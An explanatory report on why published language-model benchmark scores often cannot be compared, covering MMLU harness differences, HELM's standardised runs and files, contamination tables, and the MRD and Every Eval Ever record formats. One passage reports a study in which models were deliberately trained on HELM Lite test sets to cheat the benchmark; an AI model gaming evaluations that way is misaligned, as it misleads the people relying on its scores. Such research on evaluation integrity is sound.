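# Reproducibility records for language model evaluations: what they should contain, the HELM precedent, and whether they make scores comparable

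## Why two published scores may not be comparable

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to score a language model. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and buyers, regulators and other researchers use them to rank models. A score depends on the model, the items the evaluator chose, their wording, the software that ran the test and the rule for marking each output right or wrong. An evaluation record is a structured, machine-readable file that states how someone ran an evaluation and what they found. Most published scores come without some of this information.

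In 2023, two scores were in circulation for Meta's LLaMA-65B model on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), 63.7 and 48.8. MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects with four options per question. The lower score came from the software behind the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking maintained by the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Users noticed that the leaderboard's LLaMA scores were well below those in the paper that introduced the model, *LLaMA* (2023), which reports 63.4 for LLaMA-65B.

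In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face staff describe running the same models on the same MMLU questions with three harnesses. A harness is the software that turns questions into prompts, queries the model and scores the answers. The three were the original code from the benchmark's creators, the harness in Stanford's HELM evaluation suite, and the January 2023 version of a harness from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI.

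| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B scores 6.6 points higher than Falcon-40B with HELM's code but 3.9 points lower with EleutherAI's. No fixed correction would convert one set of scores into the other, because switching from HELM's code to EleutherAI's lowers LLaMA-65B's score by 14.9 points but raises the score of GPT-NeoX-20B, which did little better than guessing with HELM's code, by 7.7.

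The three prompts were almost alike. The original code's prompt began with a line naming the subject, followed by the question and the lettered options. HELM kept the subject line and added "Question:" before the question. EleutherAI's harness also added "Question:", but it dropped the subject line and put "Choices:" above the options.

The harnesses differed more in how they determined the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as the answer. HELM had the model generate its most probable next token and checked whether it was the correct letter. Hugging Face gives the example of a model whose most probable next token is the word "Zygote", but which ranks the correct letter first among the four, so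 the original code marks the answer right and HELM marks it wrong.

EleutherAI's harness compared whole answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it, by adding up the logarithms of their tokens' probabilities. Each logarithm is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to get lower totals, and an evaluator can divide by the number of tokens to offset this. A model can favour the right letter and still give a wrong answer a higher total because of its text. Hugging Face changed the prompt and the reading method together, so its figures do not show how much of the 14.9 points each change caused.

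EleutherAI's contributors soon rewrote their MMLU code to match the original, so even "MMLU, EleutherAI harness" can refer to two different tests, depending on the version. In the leaderboard's discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user traced part of the problem to how an earlier version split text into tokens, and estimated that a later version would raise LLaMA models' scores by about five points.

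Nobody now chooses between LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B, but the same kind of mismatch persists. Stanford CRFM complained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) that model creators were reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompting. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 public results and found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same model on the same benchmark and metric. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%. This threshold doesn't account for sampling noise, so chance may explain some of those gaps. Of the roughly 100,000 results, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few settings that Reuel and colleagues treat as the minimum for a rerun. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, made the same complaint about the coding scores of models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and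 Anthropic all released in one week of September 2026.

Some scores agree across evaluators. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, with the published scores of eight leading models from 2023 to 2025, and found no significant differences. The standard errors were two to three points, so the comparison could only have detected gaps of roughly four to six points or more, and it covered one model per developer on one simple benchmark. The result is still decent evidence against assuming that developers routinely inflate their scores.

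### One item, from dataset to average

One of the MMLU questions that Hugging Face printed asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The dataset entry contains the question, four options and the correct answer, A. An evaluator makes a series of choices to turn entries like this into a published percentage.

The evaluator has to pick a version of the dataset. MMLU has stayed fairly stable, but other datasets change. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, repaired some tasks for version 4.0, dropped those that had become too easy and reset the limits on time, processor and memory. The benchmark's name therefore does not identify the test without a version number. Evaluators also sometimes run only part of a dataset. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested two of its models on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding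 benchmark, because of infrastructure trouble. And if a test item or a near copy of it is in the model's training data (called overlap or contamination), the model may be answering from memory.

Next the harness builds the prompt, the text that the model receives. For MMLU it usually puts five solved questions before the real one ("five-shot"), and the choice and order of these examples can affect the score. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) reports results for two common prompt styles on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. One style lists the lettered options, and the other omits them and compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer texts. Mistral-7B scored 72.4% with the options listed and 50.1% without them. GPT-NeoX-20B scored higher without them, at 38.0% compared with 26.6%.

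Newer models seem less sensitive to evaluation settings, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI found that four popular evaluation libraries each used a different prompt for GPQA Diamond. When it varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to be statistically significant on 198 questions.

Decoding settings control how the model then generates its answer. Temperature sets how random the choice of each token is. The maximum output length can cut off a correct line of reasoning before the model gives an answer. Evaluators may think they control this limit when they don't. Epoch AI found that some companies serving open models set lower length limits than they advertised, and that others returned empty responses.

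A coding task may take hundreds of steps, so the evaluator runs the model in a scaffold, the code that gives it tools, memory and a stopping rule. According to Epoch AI, switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores also vary between runs of the same set-up. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts at the same benchmark and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

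Next, the harness has to find the answer in the model's output. If the model writes a paragraph ending "so the first option is correct", a rule that searches for a lone capital letter finds nothing, but a looser rule finds A. The harness then scores this item by giving one point for A and none for anything else. For a coding task, it runs a test suite. For open-ended questions, evaluators often have a second language model grade the answer, and the choice of grader then also affects the score.

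Finally, two MMLU scores can differ because researchers average the results differently. MMLU's 57 subjects have different numbers of questions. Dividing all correct answers by all questions (a micro-average) gives larger subjects more weight, while averaging the subject scores (a macro-average) counts every subject equally. Biderman and colleagues put the difference at several percentage points. They note that the official script uses the micro-average and that researchers often do not report which they used. A reader who has the item-level results, meaning the prompt, output and score for every item, can compute either.

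### Rerunning, replicating and comparing

People want these details for three different purposes, and a record that serves one may be useless for another.

Rerunning the same code requires the most exact information, including the harness revision, the dataset files, the model version and who served it, the decoding settings, and sometimes the versions of supporting software. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran a HELM benchmark that asks whether two product listings describe the same product. They used the same input files, recipe and random seed, but none of their 1,000 test items matched the original 1,000, because a newer version of a common data-handling library had put the rows in a different order before sampling. Few evaluators document their runs in that much detail. Epoch AI publishes task definitions that it describes as extremely close to the code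 it ran, and has said it plans to tie each run to an exact revision in future.

Reaching the same finding with new code doesn't require the old software, and copying it would carry over any bugs. The second team needs a clear statement of the finding, the wording of the prompts, the scoring rule, a description of the items and some measure of uncertainty, so that it can tell whether its own result agrees. Biderman and colleagues liken the usual process to a game of telephone, in which each team reimplements a benchmark from the last team's description and details get lost. They consider full prompts necessary but not sufficient for reproduction. The claim that LLaMA-65B outperforms Falcon-40B on MMLU holds in two of Hugging Face's three implementations, which is more useful to know than whether a score of 63.7 can be reproduced exactly.

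To compare two scores, a reader needs the same facts about both evaluations. In a like-for-like comparison, the evaluations differ only in the thing being compared, usually the model. Outsiders don't have to be able to repeat either evaluation. If one laboratory tests two private models with the same harness, items and settings, the comparison can be sound even though nobody else can rerun it. Scores can also be repeatable without being comparable. Hugging Face identified the exact code behind all three of its columns, so anyone with the model and enough hardware could try to regenerate both 63.7 and 48.8, but the difference between them would not show whether one copy of LLaMA-65B was better than another. Reuel and colleagues therefore treat repeatability and comparability separately. They check a single result for the settings needed to rerun it, and assess comparability only where at least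 two reports exist.

### What makes a record machine-readable

A person can read "MMLU (5-shot): 63.7" in a table and guess what it means. A program cannot do so reliably, because the next paper may put the number of examples in a footnote and the software in an appendix, or mention neither. A machine-readable record puts each fact in a named field with a fixed type, so that a program can find the score without interpreting prose. The rules that say which fields a record has, what type each takes and which are required are its schema. Here is a shortened record of the HELM run of LLaMA-65B, with field names from the schema that Batzner and colleagues propose:

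```json
{
  "model_info": {"id": "meta/llama-65b"},
  "eval_library": {"name": "HELM", "version": "cab5d89"},
  "evaluation_results": [{"evaluation_name": "MMLU", "score_details": {"score": 0.637}}]
}
```

A complete record would need more fields than this. But if a second record had a score of 0.488 and listed EleutherAI's harness under `eval_library`, a program could already flag the difference in software before anyone ranked the scores. It could also reject a record that lacks a required field or has a word where a number belongs. It could not check whether the entries are true or supply facts that nobody recorded. In the database that Batzner and colleagues built, 98% of the rows either omit the platform that served the model or list it as unknown.

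### An invented example

Suppose that Developer X announces that its new model, X, scored 74.0% (370 correct answers) on a set of 500 questions, each with a date, and that an independent laboratory has published a score of 70.0% (350 correct) for a rival, model Y, on the same set. X's score is first-party, meaning that the model's developer reported it, and Y's is third-party, meaning that someone independent of the developer did. Each announcement gives only the name of the question set and the percentage.

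A customer choosing between the two models wants to know whether X is better. Their scores differ by four points, but changing only the harness moved LLaMA-65B's score by almost fifteen, so a difference in harness could account for the gap.

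## What HELM standardised and published

A single team can make scores comparable by testing every model with the same code. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) did this in 2022 with HELM. The HELM paper, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022), reports results for 30 models from 12 organisations. The team also published the prompts it sent to the models and the text it got back, so HELM is an early example of how much an evaluation record can contain.

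Before HELM, developers mostly picked their own tests. Liang and colleagues found 405 datasets across 33 earlier evaluations. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and a model from Anthropic had no datasets in common, and the team could find no public results for several commercial models.

The team chose 16 tests as its core set. Earlier work had tested each model on an average of 17.9% of them, and HELM raised this to 96.0%. These percentages cover 28 of the models, so about 80 of the 448 combinations of model and test had a result before HELM and about 430 had one afterwards. The 17.9% includes results obtained under different conditions. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, some developers reported scores for models they had trained further on the task (fine-tuning), and others for models given only a prompt. The share of results that readers could compare directly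 was therefore below 17.9%.

### Scenarios, adaptation and metrics

HELM describes every evaluation by its scenario, adaptation method and set of metrics. A scenario is a use for a language model, such as answering exam questions in anatomy, with a list of items (called instances) that represent it. Each item has an input and a list of reference answers. In one anatomy item from MMLU, the input is a question about the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state, and the references are four terms, with "homeostasis" marked as correct. HELM classifies scenarios by task, language and domain, where domain means the genre of the text, who wrote it and when. Nine of the 16 core scenarios are question-answering tests. The others cover search, summarisation, sentiment, toxic comments and miscellaneous classification.

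Adaptation is the procedure that gets a general-purpose model to perform the scenario. HELM does this by prompting. The software puts the item into a prompt, usually adds some solved examples and sets the options for generating the answer. Liang and colleagues treat each model as a black box that receives text and returns text with probabilities, so they could use the same procedure for models that anyone can download and models that run only on a company's servers.

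Metrics turn the outputs into numbers. HELM has seven categories:

- accuracy
- calibration, or how well the model's probabilities match how often it is right
- robustness, which is accuracy when the software adds typos and similar changes to the input
- fairness, which includes accuracy when the software changes the dialect of the input
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

The team measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of core scenario and metric category. A model's results on the other metrics sometimes differ greatly from its accuracy. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, TNLG v2 from Microsoft and NVIDIA had the third-highest accuracy, at 72.6%. Its score fell to 38.9% on the altered inputs that HELM uses to measure robustness.

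Another 26 scenarios tested narrower skills and risks, bringing the total to 42. The project made 4,939 runs, each of one model on one scenario. These took about 17 million queries, $38,001 of commercial model use and about 19,500 GPU hours.

### The settings HELM fixed

By default, each prompt contained five solved examples from the scenario's training set, or fewer if five did not fit. For classification tasks, the software went through the categories from most to least common and picked a random example of each. Every test item in a run got the same examples. In its GPT-3 paper, OpenAI had picked new examples for each test item, which evens out the effect of a lucky or unlucky choice. Liang and colleagues considered a fixed set more realistic, because someone with a new task may have only a few examples, but they knew it would make scores depend more on which examples were picked.

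To measure how much scores depend on the examples in the prompt, HELM repeated each run three times with different examples. For 24 of 28 models, the median gap between the best and worst of the three scores was below three points. The gap was much larger in some scenarios. In the version of NaturalQuestions that gives the model a relevant passage along with a question from Google search, the median gap was 17.3 points. OpenAI's davinci model scored 37.6, 61.1 and 63.6 on that version with the three sets of examples.

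The team used at most 1,000 test items per run, even when the full test set was larger. The three repeats changed only the solved examples, so the spread between them does not reflect the error from sampling the items. For a score near 50% on 1,000 items, the standard error from sampling is about 1.6 points. Liang and colleagues warn that some of their claims may not be statistically significant with three repeats and 1,000 items.

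The decoding settings depended on the scenario but not on the model. The paper gives these settings for TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and CNN/DailyMail, a news summarisation task:

| Setting | TruthfulQA | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples (maximum) | 5 | 5 |
| Temperature | 0 | 0.3 |
| Output length (maximum) | 5 tokens | 128 tokens |
| Text that ends the output | New line | Closing brace |
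| Outputs per prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Test items (maximum) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs | 3 | 3 |

For short answers, Liang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the model always produced its most probable token. They ended each output mainly with a stop marker, such as a new line, and used the length limit as a backup. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the same token limit can allow one model more text than another. They did not test how much other decoding settings would have changed the scores.

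The HELM team had less control over the models, because companies can update a model without changing its name, and not all of them announce it. The team recorded version names where it could get them, published the time of its queries and assumed that no model changed during the tests.

### The files from a HELM run

HELM's software saves the details of each run in a folder of JSON files. Stanford CRFM's *Tutorial* demonstrates this with GPT-2, an old and small OpenAI model, on ten anatomy and ten philosophy questions from MMLU. The two runs produce two folders, each with these files:

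| File | Contents | Question a reader can settle with it |
|---|---|---|
| `run_spec.json` | The scenario, adaptation settings and metrics | What did the evaluator set out to run? |
| `scenario.json` | The scenario and the items used | What was the model tested on? |
| `scenario_state.json` | Every request to the model and every response | What exactly did the model receive and return? |
| `per_instance_stats.json` | The metrics for each item | Which items did the model get right? |
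| `stats.json` | The metrics aggregated over all items | What was the overall result? |

A typical published score amounts to one number from `stats.json`. If a model's score looks too low, a reader can use `per_instance_stats.json` to find the items it failed and `scenario_state.json` to read its responses. The responses may show that the model was wrong, or that it answered correctly in a form the scoring rule missed. Someone with only the overall score would have to rerun the test to find out.

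The settings and the items need separate files because the same settings do not guarantee the same items. When an evaluator limits the number of items, HELM shuffles the dataset before choosing them, and the 2026 rerun by Batzner and colleagues drew an entirely different sample with the same settings. The files follow HELM's structure, so software that uses another schema has to convert them first.

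Stanford CRFM's *Downloading Raw Results* gives the location of the files for all HELM projects, which are in public cloud storage that needs no login. Most projects take up a few hundred gigabytes, and the original, now called HELM Classic, takes up more than five terabytes. Readers can download a single version to save space. A record with every prompt and output is still far larger than one with only settings and scores, so an evaluator has to plan for storing it.

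Some public results come from test data that is not public. Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* divides the benchmarks in MedHELM, a later medical version of HELM, into public, gated and private. Gated benchmarks require credentials or approval, and only specific organisations can use the private ones.

### Gaps and contamination

Liang and colleagues began with a broad classification of scenarios and metrics, then chose the part they could test. This let them list what they had left out, and the paper has a chapter on missing scenarios, metrics, models and adaptation methods. It names medical, financial, educational and customer-service text as important areas without coverage, and calls the omission of one task, turning structured data into text, an oversight. *Language Models are Changing AI*, the post by Bommasani, Liang and Lee that launched the project, also lists languages other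 than English, copywriting, and measures of how people interact with models as gaps.

Readers can use these lists to judge how far to generalise from HELM. The paper separately explains why particular models lack particular scores, so readers can tell technical failures from tests that nobody tried to run. Five models did not return the probabilities that some scenarios require. Two models from the company AI21 Labs failed on one version of NaturalQuestions because of a tokenisation error, and faulty probabilities ruled out both search scenarios for all three AI21 models. The core-scenario cases that the paper names add up to 18 missing combinations of model and scenario out of 448, which matches the 4% that HELM did not cover.

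Contamination was harder to document because developers held most of the evidence. Liang and colleagues compiled developers' disclosures into a table of models and scenarios. They call contamination strong if the model was trained on extensive data from the same source as the test, and weak if it was trained on only a small fraction of that data. They count exposure to similar data as well as to the test items, because a model trained on similar data is no longer learning the task from five examples.

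The table has 75 entries, 15 strong and 60 weak. Six of the strong ones concern T0++, whose training tasks included six of HELM's core scenarios. All 60 weak entries are based on OpenAI's own analysis of GPT-3. Of these, 24 are for GPT-3 models, and the other 36 are for later OpenAI models that HELM flagged because OpenAI had built them from GPT-3.

A model's absence from this table is not evidence that its training data was clean. Models from Cohere and AI21 Labs, which did not disclose their training data, have no entries, while OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-3 led to entries for ten models. Tsinghua University's GLM-130B also has no entry, although it was trained on some of the multitask data introduced with T0++, according to the paper's appendix. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the extent of contamination and its effect on their results remain largely unclear.

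Public test items also make it easier to train on the test. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained models to cheat, using the test sets of all ten scenarios in HELM Lite, a smaller successor to the original benchmark. They then evaluated the models with HELM Lite's own set-up. HELM's run files cover only the test itself, so they could not directly reveal such training.

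### Running every model is different from asking for disclosure

HELM's scores are comparable mainly because one team produced them, using the same items, prompts and scoring rules for every model. The published files let outsiders check the work. If many organisations run their own tests and then fill in the same form, readers may learn from it that the prompts differed, but filling it in doesn't remove that difference.

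Central testing requires access to every model. Of HELM's 30 models, ten could be downloaded by anyone, 17 were available through restricted interfaces, and three were closed models whose owners gave the team access. Several companies also provided free credits. The team had no access to Google's PaLM or DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and it could not afford to test all of OpenAI's models as fully as planned. In the invented example, a HELM-style comparison would need one laboratory to run both X and Y, and Developer X could refuse access.

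HELM did depend on developers to disclose facts about their models, and its record of those facts is much weaker. Liang and colleagues asked OpenAI to confirm the training procedure, release dates and sizes of its newer models but did not receive formal confirmation. One of these models, text-davinci-002, was the most accurate in the study. The paper could not give its size, although HELM's files contain every prompt the team sent to it.

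HELM shows that an evaluator can publish a nearly complete record of its own tests, at least if it has the storage and the right to release the data. It is much weaker evidence that competing developers would fill in a shared form fully and consistently, since doing so was not part of HELM.

### One prompting method for every model

Using the same prompts for every model can favour some models over others. HELM's own experiments provide some of the best evidence for this. Like Biderman and colleagues, the team tested two methods for multiple-choice questions. One lists all the options in a single prompt, and the other puts each option in a separate prompt and compares their probabilities. The team also tried a variant of the second method that adjusts for how probable the answer's text would be without the question.

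The choice reversed the order of two models on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science:

| Method | OPT-175B (Meta) | Anthropic-LM (52B) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts, adjusted | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| Separate prompts | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| All options together | 30.9% | 69.6% |

OPT-175B leads Anthropic's model by 2.8 points with the adjusted method and trails it by 38.7 points when all options are presented together. If each model is scored with its best method, Anthropic's model leads by 11 points. All three comparisons use consistent rules, but a buyer would get a very different impression from each.

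Prompt wording had large effects too. When the prompt included a passage, Anthropic's model scored 67.3% on NaturalQuestions with one format, but the same format cut the score of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, from about 60% to 8.5%. HELM also included five solved examples in each prompt for T0++, although the model's developers had designed it to work without any.

Liang and colleagues reply that their prompts represent those of ordinary users, who write simple prompts and don't tune them for each model, and that a good model should cope with such prompts. They suggest that it may be desirable for models to be interoperable, so that the same prompts work well for all of them. They also recommend that developers state how others should evaluate their models. They don't claim to have solved the problem, though, and say that the OpenBookQA result raises fundamental questions about whether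 uniform standardisation is fair.

Their reply is reasonable for prompt wording. It is less convincing for the multiple-choice methods, because ordinary users do not compare the probabilities of answers in separate prompts. The evaluator chooses the method, and readers need to know which one it was. The paper's list of default methods omits OpenBookQA, so readers have to look for the adaptation settings in `run_spec.json`.

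Stanford CRFM later moved away from a single set-up for all models. It provides separate configuration files for running HELM Lite on models that follow instructions and on those that don't. The file for instruction-following models has "output format instructions" in its name, which suggests that it tells them how to lay out their answers. Another leaderboard, AIR-Bench, has separate files for reasoning and non-reasoning models. This may be fairer to each group, but the prompts are no longer the same when comparing models from different groups.

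### Later leaderboards and maintenance mode

HELM grew into a family of leaderboards. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) introduced a lighter set of scenarios, and later versions covered images, audio, medicine, safety and languages such as Arabic. The project's home page, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists ten papers that used the software to evaluate models.

HELM's settings changed over time. HELM Classic and HELM Lite used only five of MMLU's 57 subjects to save effort, whereas the separate MMLU leaderboard that Stanford CRFM launched in 2024 covers all 57. Two MMLU scores from HELM can therefore come from different sets of questions. HELM Classic also went from three sets of solved examples to one in version 0.2.4, and the later leaderboards in the rerun instructions use one too, so their results no longer show how much a score depends on which examples are used.

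HELM's rankings can change between versions even when no model's score does. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), HELM ranked models by their average win rate over the 16 core scenarios. A win rate is the share of comparisons with other models in which a model scores higher. Adding a weak model raises the win rates of the models that beat it. Version 0.2.2 had 37 models and version 0.2.3 added seven more, so a reported win rate needs a version number and a list of the models compared.

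The rerun instructions use two different names for the maximum number of test items. The sample command takes it from a variable called `MAX_EVAL_INSTANCES`, which the script sets to 1,000. The settings for the MMLU leaderboard specify 10,000, but under the name `NUM_EVAL_INSTANCES`, which the command doesn't use. Someone who adds those settings to the script would therefore still run it with a limit of 1,000 items.

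HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers maintain the project as time allows, and the code and existing leaderboards stay available. The maintainers will not add new features or publish new evaluations on the leaderboards. They still accept fixes for significant bugs, updates when companies change their interfaces, and code that adds notable models or scenarios. Others may use and modify the software under its open-source licence.

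In the policy, Stanford CRFM warns that the core software will probably outlast many of the tests. Some scenarios and models depend on outside services that may change or shut down, so it advises users to check that the scenarios and models they need still work. The saved prompts and outputs will stay readable after a company retires a model, even though nobody can then rerun the test. But models that HELM had not tested by June 2026 will not get an official HELM score. Anyone who wants to compare them with older models will have to run the tests themselves or rely on records from other evaluators.

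## Choosing a format for the record

An evaluator who uses a harness other than HELM's, or who has only a score from a paper, needs a format that isn't tied to one program. Researchers proposed two machine-readable formats in 2025 and 2026. The Minimum Reproducibility Disclosure (MRD) focuses on dates and on overlap between test and training data, while Every Eval Ever (EEE) covers mainly the score and how the evaluator obtained it. EEE also has a public database.

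EEE is the better starting point for most evaluators, mainly because the MRD template has no field for a score. But EEE has no dedicated fields for training dates or overlap, so anyone who needs them has to add them.

### The Minimum Reproducibility Disclosure

The MRD comes from *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey that defines memory as any lasting state that a model can draw on later and that affects its outputs. This covers facts learned in training, text in the current prompt, documents retrieved from outside and notes from earlier conversations. A system might answer a question about a recent event from any of these. If its score rises, the model may have improved, or someone may have given it newer documents.

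Zhang and colleagues describe three test conditions to separate these explanations. In the parametric-only condition, the model answers without documents or tools. In offline retrieval, it searches a collection frozen on a known date. In online retrieval, it uses sources that keep changing. A study that claims a change in capability should include a parametric-only or offline baseline that uses the same data and time period. The MRD contains the facts readers need to check this. Zhang and colleagues intend it to enable "like-for-like comparisons" and to supplement the rules of individual tests.

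The checklist has eight groups of fields:

| Group | Information required |
|---|---|
| Temporal governance | Period covered by the training data, date of the document collection, date of the test set |
| Freshness | How often the sources change, and what counts as an unanswerable question |
| Leakage auditing | De-duplication method and threshold, share of overlap, known contamination |
| Model and parameters | Model version, decoding settings, random seed |
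| Retrieval | Search method, number of passages, how the system combines and re-ranks them |
| Memory settings | Mode of operation, how many earlier turns the system can replay, when it declines to answer |
| Resources and cost | Hardware, unit cost, speed |
| Limitations | Main threats to the result and how sensitive it is to them |

Appendix A of the survey supplies a template in YAML, a plain-text format that uses indentation to show which facts belong together. These lines come from its section on overlap, with the template's sample values:

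```yaml
leakage_overlap_auditing:
  thresholds: {"near_dup_jaccard": 0.85}
  impact_fraction:
    train∩test: 0.012
```

The threshold sets how similar two texts must be to count as near-duplicates. The last line shows a 1.2% overlap between training and test data. Because every MRD has the same layout, software can compare two files line by line and list the differences. The template also has a place to list undisclosed fields and the reason for withholding them, such as privacy or a confidentiality agreement.

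The template has no fields for the refusal threshold, the replay limit or the definition of an unanswerable question, although the checklist has all three under "required fields". It also doesn't specify which entries are compulsory or what type each must have. Zhang and colleagues call the MRD a schema, but a program could not use the template alone to check whether a record is valid.

A bigger problem for most evaluators is that the template has no field for the benchmark's name, the prompts, the score or item-level results. Elsewhere in the survey, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting the answer text, cited evidence, confidence and refusals under every test condition, but the template has no fields for these either. An MRD therefore needs an accompanying paper or results file.

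The template is also designed for a particular kind of study. Its `claim_type` field offers two values, one for changes in capability and one for claims about up-to-date knowledge. Neither fits the invented example well, because Developer X only announced a score for a new model.

Judging by citations, the MRD had not become a standard reference by 2026. The paper that introduced EEE cites about 100 works, many of them on evaluation and documentation, but not the survey. This is weak evidence about adoption, but an evaluator who chooses the MRD can't assume that readers will have software for it.

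### What an EEE record contains

EEE is a project of the EvalEval Coalition, a research community that works on AI evaluation. Batzner and colleagues describe it as a translation layer above the harnesses. Its schema gives results from different harnesses, leaderboards and papers a common structure, but EEE does not run any tests itself.

The team gathered structured feedback from about 40 researchers and informal feedback from about 110. It gave a piece of information its own field only if at least one harness or published result already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and the team expected others to be able to report it in future. These conditions favour facts that harnesses already log. That may be why training dates have no field, since a harness cannot detect when a model's training data ended.

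An EEE record is a JSON file about one evaluation run of one model. Version 0.2.2, which the coalition was reviewing in July 2026, has nine top-level fields:

| Field | Required? | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `schema_version` | Yes | Version of the schema |
| `evaluation_id` | Yes | Identifier for the run |
| `retrieved_timestamp` | Yes | When someone created the record |
| `source_metadata` | Yes | Where the result came from and who ran the evaluation |
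| `eval_library` | Yes | Name and version of the harness |
| `model_info` | Yes | The model, its developer and how the evaluator accessed it |
| `evaluation_results` | Yes | One entry for each score |
| `evaluation_timestamp` | No | When the evaluation took place |
| `detailed_evaluation_results` | No | Link to the item-level results |

Each entry in `evaluation_results` must give the name of the evaluation, the source of the dataset, the score and what the metric means, including whether lower is better. Batzner and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.31, which is good on a toxicity metric but poor on a coding test that measures the share of problems solved.

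The decoding settings go in `generation_config`, which is optional. The date of the evaluation is also optional, although the date of the record is required. A record made today from a 2023 paper could therefore pass the check without showing that the result is from 2023.

The `source_metadata` field distinguishes first-party from third-party results, but contributors have had trouble with it. It also allows the value `self`, for evaluations run by whoever contributes the record. If a developer submits its own score, both `first_party` and `self` seem to apply. The field is also difficult to fill in for scores taken from websites that collect them from many places, because the site that publishes a score may not have run the test. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a list of comments on version 0.2.2, shows that the definition was still an open issue in July 2026. One proposed fix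 is to base the value on who produced the original score and list the website separately.

The reviewers also found that the schema has no way to mark a combined score. An entry for HELM's mean win rate looks the same to software as an entry for a single benchmark, so one reviewer's program has to guess which is which. Anyone who averages all the entries in a record that includes a combined score would count some results twice.

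The schema does not allow new top-level fields, but several blocks of the record have an `additional_details` area where contributors can put extra facts. The contributor guide suggests using the one in `model_info` for facts such as the number of parameters, and a training cutoff could go there too. But one evaluator might name the cutoff field `training_cutoff` and another `knowledge_date`, so a program could not reliably find and compare the two. Evaluators should publish the names and meanings of any fields they add.

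### The item-level file

The main record can link to a second file with one line for each test item. The link includes the number of lines and a checksum, a code that changes if anyone alters the file. Each line must contain the input, the method used to find the answer in the output, and the score. It also has the model's output or, for a conversation or an agent task, the full sequence of messages with any tool calls.

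Each line can also have an optional content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the item's text. It can catch errors that item numbers miss. When Batzner and colleagues reran HELM's product-matching benchmark and drew a different sample, all 1,000 item numbers in the old and new files still matched. Someone who joined the files by number would have compared answers to different questions. None of the hashes matched, which exposed the problem.

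EEE's software for HELM files computes the hash from the full prompt and the first correct answer, so the same question will have different hashes if two evaluators word the prompt differently. A match is still good evidence that the items are the same.

Item-level files also let other researchers do analyses that the original evaluator never planned. For example, Batzner and colleagues used 69 models' answers to GPQA Diamond to estimate how hard each question was, which they could not have done with overall scores.

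### Converting existing results

Few evaluators would write these files by hand. Batzner and colleagues provide converters for HELM, EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute.

The HELM converter needs four of the five files in a HELM run folder. The fifth, `stats.json`, is optional, but without it the record may have no overall score. The converter for EleutherAI's harness makes a separate record for each task. It produces item-level results only if the evaluator saved them during the run and asks for them at conversion. Inspect keeps a whole run in one log, from which its converter can extract the prompt template, the available tools, the limits on the run and the details of any model that graded the answers.

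Conversion can change what a file appears to show. If the converter for EleutherAI's harness finds no numerical score for an item, it enters zero and marks the answer as wrong, so a scoring failure looks like a model failure. The HELM converter looks for an exact-match score for each item and, if there isn't one, compares the output with the reference answers, which may not be how HELM scored the item. A sensible check before publishing is to compare the average of the converted item scores with the original overall score, provided that both use the same metric.

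Volunteers have written more converters for leaderboards and other public sources, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. These converters can only copy what the source published, so if a leaderboard omits the temperature, the EEE record will too.

### Validation and corrections

Contributors submit records through Hugging Face. EEE's validator checks that the required fields are present, each entry has the right type and any linked files exist. It flags likely duplicates but does not reject them, because a second run of the same test is useful information. Contributors can run a version of the validator on their own computers before submitting, and a maintainer reviews each submission after the validator has checked it.

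Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody may overwrite or delete it. To correct a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one gets a pointer to it. If the source data was faulty, the maintainers mark the record as retracted and give a reason. This protects anyone who has already used the old record, because readers can still see what their analysis was based on.

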